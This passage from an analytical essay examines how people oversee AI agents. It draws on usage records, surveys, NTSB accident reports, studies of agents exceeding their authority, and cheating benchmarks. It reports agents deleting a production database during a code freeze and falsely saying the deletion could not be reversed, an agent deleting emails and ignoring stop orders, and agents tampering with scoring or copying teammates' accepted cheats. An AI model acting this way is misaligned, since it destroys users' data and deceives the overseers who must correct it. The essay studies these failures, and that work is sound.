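| Sessions flagged | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if sessions in auto mode ran longer and contained more actions that looked suspicious. The difference in flagging could also be in the opposite direction, and then auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the published one.

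Users also chose their mode, possibly based on the task. If they kept manual approval for high-stakes changes to live systems, as Anthropic recommends, sessions with manual approval had more opportunities to damage a live database, regardless of which mode was safer.

Even in a session with manual approval, the user may never have seen the harmful action, because a broad rule, such as the one for Python, lets matching commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets such rules aside and sends the commands to its classifier. The comparison may therefore be partly between a classifier and a rule that somebody wrote months earlier, with nobody judging the action when it ran.

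To compare the two modes causally, a study would randomly assign users to one or the other, then grade a random sample of all their sessions. The study of 1,053 testers came closer to this because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands, but none of those commands could do any harm. Still, if the grading is right, some people suffered serious damage they had not asked for while nominally approving the agent's actions.

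### What users complain about

Usage records rarely show what a user had expected. Mittal and colleagues looked for evidence of users' expectations in 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities. They used a language model to pick out posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect, leaving out service outages and tasks that were too hard for the agent.

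The model found 4,367 such posts, or 2.7% of the total. It found only about two-thirds of the failures that the researchers identified in a hand-labelled sample, so the count is probably too low. Frustrating or dramatic failures are also more likely to prompt a post, and most of the posts came from communities for programmers or for people who run models on their own computers.

Users most often complained that the agent kept running without making progress (15.4% of reported failures), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) or departed from the expected or agreed course of work (11.5%). Such departures limit how much checking a plan protects users. One user described approving a plan and then finding that the agent had quietly done something else.

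People also complained more often that an agent had taken a consequential action without asking than that it had asked unnecessarily (1.2%). But people may be more likely to post about an unapproved action than about an unnecessary question, which wastes only a moment, so the difference doesn't show that they wanted more prompts of every kind.

In the follow-up study, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 frequent users of agents to recall an agent failure they had experienced. Only 36 described a specific one, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds in the researchers' classification. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five of the kinds. For each of the 23 kinds, at least one person then reported having experienced it. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Surveys that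 only ask what went wrong may therefore miss failures that people would recognise. However, the scenarios could also have led some participants to count vague memories as examples.

Users tended to rate the kinds of failure that were hardest to notice as the most severe, and the correlation was fairly strong (−0.61). Getting around a security control averaged 4.24 out of 5 for severity, while asking for unnecessary confirmation averaged 1.93. One explanation is that a hidden failure has longer to do damage. Another is that people call a failure severe partly because they doubt they would catch it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

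People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less severe than people who only thought it could happen, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that such failures are easy to repair, or grown used to them. One participant threw away the agent's changes and redid the work, but called the failure only slightly serious. The study also recruited frequent users, so it missed anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience.

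People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often reported rewriting their instructions or checking the work themselves. The participant who redid the work now reads every change before accepting it instead of relying on the agent's summary.

### What people would hand over

People outside programming may draw the boundaries differently. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), if the AI could do the entire task.

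The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support. Personal finance divided people, with almost as many wanting an AI to do everything as wanting it to do nothing.

| Area | Average preference | Wanted AI to do none of the task | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
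| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Participants also rated how much they would trust an AI agent, a human worker, or a human and an AI working together, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.02 for the agent, 3.41 for the human worker and 3.43 for the team. People trusted the agent least when it worked alone, but they trusted the team only about as much as the human worker. A designer who adds human review to reassure customers might hope for more trust in the team than that.

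Trust in the agent was strongly related to how much of the task people wanted to hand over. After Wheeler and colleagues controlled for other factors, people who rated their trust one point higher wanted to hand over about half a point more. Privacy concerns had no detectable relationship with how much people wanted to hand over in the same analysis. But the analysis also controlled for trust, so if privacy concerns make people trust an agent less, it would hide much of their effect.

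People who feared that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling also wanted to delegate less. Someone who enjoys planning a holiday may keep the task because they value doing it, even if an agent would do it perfectly. This differs from under-reliance in the usual sense, which means rejecting correct output.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often wanted an agent to do much of the work while a person kept some involvement or the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The written answers are stronger evidence that participants wanted involvement than that they wanted the final say. In 2,156 usable answers about how the AI should do a task, participants asked for help or collaboration in 66.2% and asked the AI to carry out the work itself in 48.0%, with some asking for both.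 They explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what it did in only 8.8%. Others may have taken that right for granted, since they were not asked about it directly.

The survey recorded what participants wanted from imagined agents, and they did not have to deal with the prompts or the mistakes. They were also unusually comfortable with AI. About 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

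Scientists have additional reasons to keep control, because they have to defend their methods as well as their results. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, describes interviews with 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. They wanted to be able to validate an agent's work, protect private data, recognise bias, see what the agent had done, and know who was responsible for the result. Many welcomed help with processing data, writing code and administrative work.

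The scientists Ai2 interviewed disagreed about which parts of research to hand to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist refused to let AI suggest what to study, whereas an anthropologist thought it could take over the routine parts of writing up methods and findings. Some feared that relying on AI would reduce learning. An early-career biologist limited their use of it while learning skills they hoped to teach. The interviews were exploratory, and the participants came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. The scientists discussed what they expected of future agents as well as their experience with current tools. The interviews help identify concerns but cannot show how common each one is.

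### What people want to control and what they check

Several of the scientists said they checked AI answers against the original publications. This can reveal a claim that its source does not support, but not a conflicting study that the agent left out, so even a scientist who checks every reference may have less control than they want. Ai2 therefore argues that researchers also need to know what an agent omitted, whether it followed the requested method, and which files it opened.

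People can become more willing to rely on an agent because its work looks checkable, before they have checked any of it. *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of agents that help scientists analyse complex data, reports that participants were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. The citations let people trace an answer to its source, but an unopened citation may reassure them as much as one they have read, so their willingness to rely on the agent does not show whether they checked.

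Survey participants and scientists wanted a say in how agents carry out important work. Claude Code's records fit this at the planning stage, where users make most of the decisions and reject many plans. The records fit less well with a wish to supervise what the agent then does, because users leave most execution decisions to it, approve nearly every permission prompt they see, and often arrange to see fewer of them.

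These choices would be consistent if people wanted to approve only a few important steps, such as the email the students' agent sent to a professor. But permission settings are a crude way to express that preference, because a user who switches off all checks to avoid routine prompts also loses the chance to stop an important action.

People may also say they value oversight because saying so takes no effort, then skip it when it delays their work. Existing evidence cannot settle this, because the survey and the usage records cover different people, and the survey asked about holidays and emotional support while most of the records concern software. A company could test this by asking its users which actions they would want to approve, then comparing each user's answers with that user's settings and decisions. Some mismatch seems likely, since many participants in Ma and colleagues' data-science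 study misjudged how much they would leave to the agent.

People may also supervise agents less well in other fields than the Claude Code records suggest. Anthropic points out that people can test software and compare versions before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort. The figures also all come from one company, and people may supervise another company's agents differently because the default settings, prompts and models differ.

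### Failures that nobody noticed

A user who overlooks a failure has no reason to interrupt the agent or complain on Reddit. In the follow-up study by Mittal and colleagues, participants were more likely to report having experienced the kinds of failure they considered easy to notice (a correlation of 0.46). These failures may be more common, but users may also miss many of the others. Only 1 of 14 people said an agent had exposed their information to outsiders, and only 5 of 17 said one had got around a security control. These numbers are hard to interpret because either failure can happen without visibly affecting the task.

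Suppose agents fail in two ways, 100 times each, and users notice 80 failures of the first kind but 10 of the second. If users report every failure they notice, the second kind will seem one-eighth as common as the first. A company that used these reports to decide what to fix would neglect the failures its users are least able to notice.

Reviewing automatic records can reveal some of what users miss. The safety system flagged only sessions that looked suspicious, so it might have missed an agent's wrong but ordinary-looking decisions. To estimate how much users overlook, a company could select sessions at random, including ones without flags or complaints, and pay experts to compare the agent's closing report with what it did. If one session in 1,000 contained serious harm, reviewers would have to examine about 10,000 sessions to find ten cases.

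## Accidents and incidents

Accident investigators work backwards from a harm to the decisions and faults that led to it, so they can find failures that nobody noticed at the time. Usage records and complaints mostly miss these failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates causes without assigning blame, has published detailed reports on two accidents involving older automation. Most of the evidence on the best-known failures of AI agents comes from what the people involved posted online.

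### A ship that lost its satellite signal

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about an hour later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and then displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR". The receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' console, where they could not easily see or hear it. Over the next 33 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship about 17 miles off its route, while the map display showed it on course.

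The officers believed they were looking at satellite positions. The system had worked well for more than three years, and earlier faults had usually set off a loud alarm. But that alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, and sounded only if they differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable came loose, both positions were calculated from the same speed and heading readings, so they agreed. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the mark.

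The ship's master had his officers plot its position on a chart every hour. They took the positions from the GPS, so the chart always agreed with the display. Comparing the GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, would have revealed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably more than ten miles off course, so a proper comparison would have shown a much larger gap. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

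Several more signals reached the bridge that evening.

| Time | Signal | Response on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | Radar showed an object where and when the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | He took it for that buoy, but it was probably another one about 15 miles away |
| 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
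| 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship and gave its position | Nobody on the bridge is known to have answered |
| 21:45 | The master asked whether the second buoy had come into view | The second officer said he had seen it, although he had not |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |

The second officer later said he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. At 22:25 the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

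The NTSB blamed over-reliance on the automation, poor training, faulty design and the second officer's failure to act on the signals. It also found that someone had left the depth alarm at zero, the setting used in port. At the usual setting of three metres, the alarm might have warned the officers as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's log with video of the operator.

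| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculated that a collision was imminent, but held back braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
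| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control as the operator steered | Began to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted where she was going. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms, and they expected the operator to handle real emergencies during that second.

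Phone records show that the operator's account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, or about 11 minutes. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction then. The report has stronger evidence of what she did than of what she believed. She may have thought the car could handle the road, or she may have been bored and knowingly taken a risk. Her behaviour fits automation complacency in either case.

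From experience, she had some reason to expect the car to cope. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she had taken over within three seconds. She may have come to depend on such alerts, as the ship's officers depended on their position alarm. But the final alert came only a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to react.

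The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising operators poorly. The company had removed the second operator from its cars in autumn 2017 and rarely reviewed videos of the one who remained. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with this braking switched on. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 cases and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

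This shows how a case report can support a claim about causes. Investigators can establish the order of events from independent records, then test whether changing one event would have changed the outcome. But they cannot divide responsibility into shares, because either an attentive operator or working emergency brakes alone might have prevented the death.

Neither the ship nor the car held conversations or behaved like a person, so both cases fit the explanation that attributes over-reliance to attention and learning.

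### A code freeze that the agent ignored

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. During this code freeze, the agent deleted the application's production (live) database. Dhaka Stream reports that the data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

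Lemkin knew before the deletion that the agent ignored code freezes, but the work was going well and the earlier violations had apparently done no lasting harm. In a post that Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces, he wrote that he had been excited to get back to work despite the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes". He also wrote that he and the agent greatly improved the application's main pages that day, before the deletion. However, he wrote the post after losing the database, so it does not show how serious the violations had seemed to him before.

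The agent told Lemkin that nobcould reverse the deletion. The Stack points out that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's introductory documentation described how to restore an earlier version of a project, including its database. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried this anyway and recovered his data. He had therefore trusted the agent's claim to some degree, even after it had disobeyed him. He may have assumed that a fluent speaker was a knowledgeable one, or he may have relied on his experience with ordinary software, where a message that a deletion is permanent is usually true.

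Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". This is not evidence of why it happened, because a language model can apologise for a mistake or explain it without an accurate record of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave better evidence when he confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable", and acknowledged a problem with the agent making changes during code freezes. The freeze was evidently only a request to the agent and did not block its access to the database.

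### From a test inbox to a real one

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems behave as people intend. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she tried OpenClaw on a test inbox early in 2026, and that it worked well for weeks and she came to trust it. In February she gave it access to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

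The real inbox was much larger. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, OpenClaw apparently dropped the instruction to wait when it compressed earlier text to make room for more. The software does this during long tasks because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. OpenClaw then began deleting messages, hundreds of them according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

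Yue noticed while it was happening. Willison describes a screenshot in which the agent reports its commands to her, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for clearing out nearly everything before a certain date. She asked what it was doing and told it to stop, but it continued. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down all its processes.

Yue had set a limit, saw the commands and tried to intervene, but the agent acted too fast for her to stop it. She was therefore not complacent in the way the Uber operator was. Her mistake came earlier, when she treated weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox as evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one. A clean record is weak evidence about conditions that never arose during it, and the test inbox was probably too small to make the software compress its text.

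The agent's own account adds confusion. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. If the software had dropped the instruction, the agent could not have been following or defying it during the deletions. It might have had the text available again by the time she asked, or it might have agreed with what her question implied. It also promised that this would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Such a promise would be some evidence about a person's future behaviour, but it is very weak evidence about an agent that may lose its instructions during the next long task.

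### Onlookers and the agents of Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention early in 2026. Some onlookers, who had delegated nothing to the agents themselves, mistook its posts for the conversation of a society of autonomous agents. The whole network was run by far fewer people than it had accounts.

A reader could see what an account had posted, but not who ran it, what instructions it had, or how many other accounts the same person ran. If one person gives 50 agents similar instructions, their agreement is hardly more informative than a single post. Agency detection may have contributed to the mistake. Readers were right that there were intentions behind the posts, but they credited the agents with some that belonged to the people running the accounts. Readers may also have believed the site's description of itself, which requires no evolved tendency to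 detect agency.

### How often agents exceed their authority

The database and inbox cases could be isolated events or examples of something common. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and turned them into 286 tasks for agents to carry out in a simulated environment. In one task, the agent had to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum, but was not authorized to post there from the user's account.

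The researchers ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and software. The overall rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). Agents that completed the task overstepped about as often as agents in general, so a user cannot infer from a good result that the agent stayed within its instructions.

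In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often in runs with only an ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or an inconvenient correct procedure (23.5%), than in runs with a malicious instruction planted by an outsider (17.6%). Another ordinary pressure is a collection of material so large that the agent loses an early detail about its limits, which closely resembles what seems to have happened in Yue's inbox.

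Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised, but their study does not support this claim for everyday use. The researchers built every task around a situation that had already led an agent astray, or a variation on one, and left the forbidden action available. If 2% of everyday tasks contained a comparable situation, and agents never overstepped in the rest, they would overstep in about 0.4% of all tasks. If half contained one, the figure would be 9.6%. The study does not show which figure is closer to the real rate. The researchers could also have missed some overstepping, because they counted only actions they had listed in advance and stopped each run after about five minutes.

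The study also differs from both incidents in that Lemkin and Yue had told their agents not to act, whereas the researchers excluded any warning against the forbidden action from the test materials. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange medical care for simulated patients, is closer to the incidents because its agents had access to a document stating when they needed consent. Agents that had read it still broke a permission rule in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that had not. These figures also come from scenarios designed to be difficult.

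Neither percentage measures how often agents cause serious damage. More than a third of the overstepping that Zhang and colleagues recorded came from tasks in which the forbidden action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy, such as reacting to the user's own proposed code change. In 91 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause such harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. This is still worrying because it suggests agents are not much more careful when more is at stake.

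Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. But the "user" was another language model, instructed to refuse any request to exceed that authority. Real people are much less reliable. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Consultation might therefore help less outside the simulation, even if it caused the better behaviour.

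### Why warning signs look plainer afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. A reader who knows that the Royal Majesty ran aground will see the red lights as an obvious sign of land, but the second officer also saw a map that showed the ship on course.

A fishing boat radioed the ship's true position almost two hours before the grounding. In hindsight this looks like the best warning, but the position was about 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was, so if he heard the call, it would have seemed to concern another ship. The call also conveyed no urgency, and most of the surrounding conversation was in Portuguese. The NTSB judged that it was reasonable for him not to respond.

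Suppose a ship like this is far off course on one voyage in 1,000, and the officer always misses the expected buoy when it is. Suppose officers also miss the buoy on one voyage in 20 when the ship is on course, perhaps because the radar fails to pick it up. In 1,000 voyages, officers would miss the buoy about once because the ship is off course and about 50 times for other reasons. On these assumptions, missing the buoy should have raised this officer's estimate of the chance that he was far off course from 0.1% to only about 2%.

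A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about 29%, and a third to about 89%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why someone who explains away each sign separately can miss what the signs mean together. Unfamiliar lights, a missing buoy and discoloured water should together have alarmed the second officer, even if each had an innocent explanation.

The second officer had reason to check even without being nearly certain that something was wrong. A 2% chance of a $7 million loss is an expected loss of $140,000, and he could have switched the radar to a longer range in seconds. Hindsight makes his error look more obvious than it was, but the check was justified even without hindsight.

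When the car in the Tempe crash first detected the pedestrian, it was still on a curve, and the NTSB thought even an attentive driver might not have seen her from there. It concluded that such a driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice her and start responding. In a test four days after the crash, a police officer saw a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone.

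Evidence can also make a warning look harder to notice than it was. Investigators who visited the road at night could see much further than the car's video suggested. The pedestrian appears in that video only about two seconds before impact, so a viewer might conclude that nobody could have stopped in time.

Yue called her error a "rookie mistake", and it looks like one to anyone who knows that the inbox's size mattered. Before the deletion, weeks of testing on a separate inbox would have seemed careful.

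### Cases that never become reports

A case report shows that something can happen and how it happened, but not how often it happens. If enough people use agents, one famous inbox deletion is consistent with agents wiping one inbox in a thousand or one in a million. Counting the inboxes that agents handled without trouble would help estimate the rate, but news stories don't cover those cases.

Publicity also depends on who was involved. Yue's story spread partly because her job is to keep AI systems under control. An office worker who lost the same messages might have told only a few colleagues. Lemkin runs a large online community and described his experiment publicly as it happened. A few days after Lemkin's case, Vanlightly came across another, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. A second case so soon makes it less likely that the first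 was unique, but people also look harder for similar stories once one has become famous. Publicity also affects which cases appear in the study by Zhang and colleagues, whose 44 original cases came from public English-language sources.

Accident records also leave out dangerous behaviour that did no harm. The operator in Tempe was not the only one to break Uber's rule against using phones in test cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had done so. But supervisors usually reviewed videos of operators only after someone had reported a problem, so this count cannot show how common the behaviour was.

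Accident records also make inattention look more common than it is, because attentive people prevent many accidents. Suppose test cars meet 1,000 hazards they cannot handle, and the operator is distracted in 100 of them. If distracted operators crash in 80% of their hazards and attentive ones in 10%, distracted operators will have 80 crashes and attentive ones 90. Investigators would find distraction in 47% of crashes, although operators were distracted in only 10% of the hazards. To learn that distraction made a crash eight times as likely, they would also need records of the 830 hazards that ended safely.

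## What past adaptation can and cannot predict

People who expect AI agents to become safe through use can point to cars, lifts, aircraft and other machines that once killed or frightened people and that most people now use without much worry. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) set out one version of this argument in order to answer it: users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so they will learn how far to trust agents too. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

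1. People adapted to earlier technologies and now use them at an acceptable risk.
2. AI agents resemble those technologies in whatever made the adaptation possible.
3. People will have time to adapt before agents do unacceptable harm.

If all three are true, people will adapt safely to agents, but the history of other machines is direct evidence only for the first. To judge whether agents are similar enough to those machines, we need to know what made people safer in the past. "People adapted" can mean genetic change, individual learning or institutional change.

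### How people adapt, and how fast

Genetic change is far too slow to help people adapt to AI agents. In the simplest model, a gene variant that gives its carriers 1% more surviving children per generation takes about 460 generations, or 11,500 years, to spread from 1% of a population to half of it. Companies have marketed agents in earnest for about two years, and approving a bad command does not reduce the number of children a user has. If mismatch theory is right about a tendency, people will keep it for as long as anyone can usefully forecast.

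People can take minutes or years to learn from their mistakes, depending on how soon they get feedback. A driver who brakes too late on a wet road feels the car slide immediately and brakes earlier next time. A user whose agent archives the wrong invoice may not find out for months. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more and interrupt more, so users do change their habits, but nobody knows whether they interrupt at the right moments.

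Institutional change usually takes years or decades. Investigators work out why something failed, and then manufacturers, regulators and employers change the equipment, the rules or the training. For this to happen, people must report failures, and somebody must have the power to act on the reports. The changes can protect people who have learned nothing themselves, such as airline passengers who have never heard of the system that stops aircraft from colliding.

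### Fifty years of safer flying

Commercial aviation best supports the argument. MIT News' *Study* reports that Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated a passenger's risk of being killed each time they board a flight.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
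| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade, though single years still vary. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. The accident rate was lower than in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average. The trend is clearer over ten years, during which fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million, according to IATA's *People, Technology, and Standards Together will Drive Safety Improvements*.

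Airlines achieved this while automation took over more of the flying, so agents could also do more work while causing less harm. But pilots did not outgrow automation complacency, which researchers have found in experts as well as novices. Barnett suggests that the improvement came from better technology, extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. These are mostly institutional changes, and he did not test how much each contributed.

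Differences between countries also suggest that adaptation does not happen automatically. In the countries with the worst records, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in 2018–2022 as in those with the best. Pilots everywhere have the same evolved tendencies, so the gap probably comes from differences in training, equipment, airports and regulation. Even aviation's institutions work imperfectly. Only about half of investigated accidents receive a final report, according to IATA's safety director, quoted in Airways' *IATA Raises Concern Over Missing Accident Reports* (2026).

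Aviation's safety record therefore supports the forecast that institutions can make agents safer over decades if they learn from failures. It gives much less support to a user's conclusion that their own agent is probably safe because it has worked well so far.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each use of an agent has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which such a record would occur 5% of the time:

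(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean actions, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. It may be much lower, and a user with other evidence of reliability can reasonably believe that it is.

This assumes that the user notices every failure. If they notice only a share *d*, an action produces a *noticed* failure with probability *p* × *d*, and the limit becomes

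*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *d*).

In a coding test, Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If a user notices the same share of an agent's failures, 300 apparently clean actions are compatible with a failure rate of 3/(300 × 0.136), or about 7%. An agent with that failure rate would fail in about 22 of the 300 actions. The user would notice three of those failures on average, but would have a 5% chance of noticing none and concluding that the agent had a perfect record. Someone reading finished emails may notice a different share of failures than the coding testers did.

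Institutions can learn more by combining users' records. If 10,000 users each take 300 actions, notice every failure and have none to report, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in a million. If they notice only 13.6% of failures, the limit rises to about seven in a million. Even then, the combined record gives a far tighter limit than any user could get alone, as long as the users' tasks are similar and they report the failures they notice.

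Even combined records may be too small when a failure is rare and terrible. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table assumes 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

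| What the test would establish, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries no more frequent than with human drivers, if the test causes none | about 4 million (from the same formula) | about 2 months |
| Deaths no more frequent than with human drivers, if the test causes none | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | about 400 years |

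By 2015, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles without a death. Under the 3/*n* rule, this record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone. They would also need other methods, and regulation that could change as evidence arrived.

The difference between injuries and deaths matters for agents too. A user can learn within weeks how often an agent misfiles newsletters, because this mistake is common and does little damage, but will learn almost nothing in that time about how often the agent deletes a database.

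### When the agent changes

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, but developers keep replacing the model inside an agent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

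| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so experience with one company's agent is a poor guide to another's. Rates also differ widely between models from the same company. Someone who learned to distrust Claude Opus 5 may be too suspicious of Opus 5.5. Someone who moved from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 4 Hydrogen would need to be more careful, even though the two Gemini models came out in the same month.

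The test used only 25 scenarios, so small gaps between rates mean little. Opus 5.5's true rate could be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers. The rates come from situations that made cheating possible, so they do not measure how often agents cheat in everyday work. They also do not rank models on every kind of risk. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that outsiders had hidden in material the models read.

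A new model makes a user's evidence about an agent partly out of date. If someone gives an agent 300 important tasks a year and its model is replaced every three months, each model does about 75 of them. If they judge each model only on its own record, they can never rule out a failure rate of 4%, even if they notice every failure. They could also use results from earlier models, but only if they had reason to think the new one behaved similarly.

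The same model can also behave differently in new surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a new task, 70% of those agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record of teammates' work. A user could supervise one agent for a year, correctly learn that it seldom cheats, and still misjudge it as soon as it joins a team of agents.

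In aviation, by contrast, an aircraft type stays in service for decades, and regulators review changes to its design before passengers fly in it. What investigators learn from one crash therefore remains useful for thousands of later flights.

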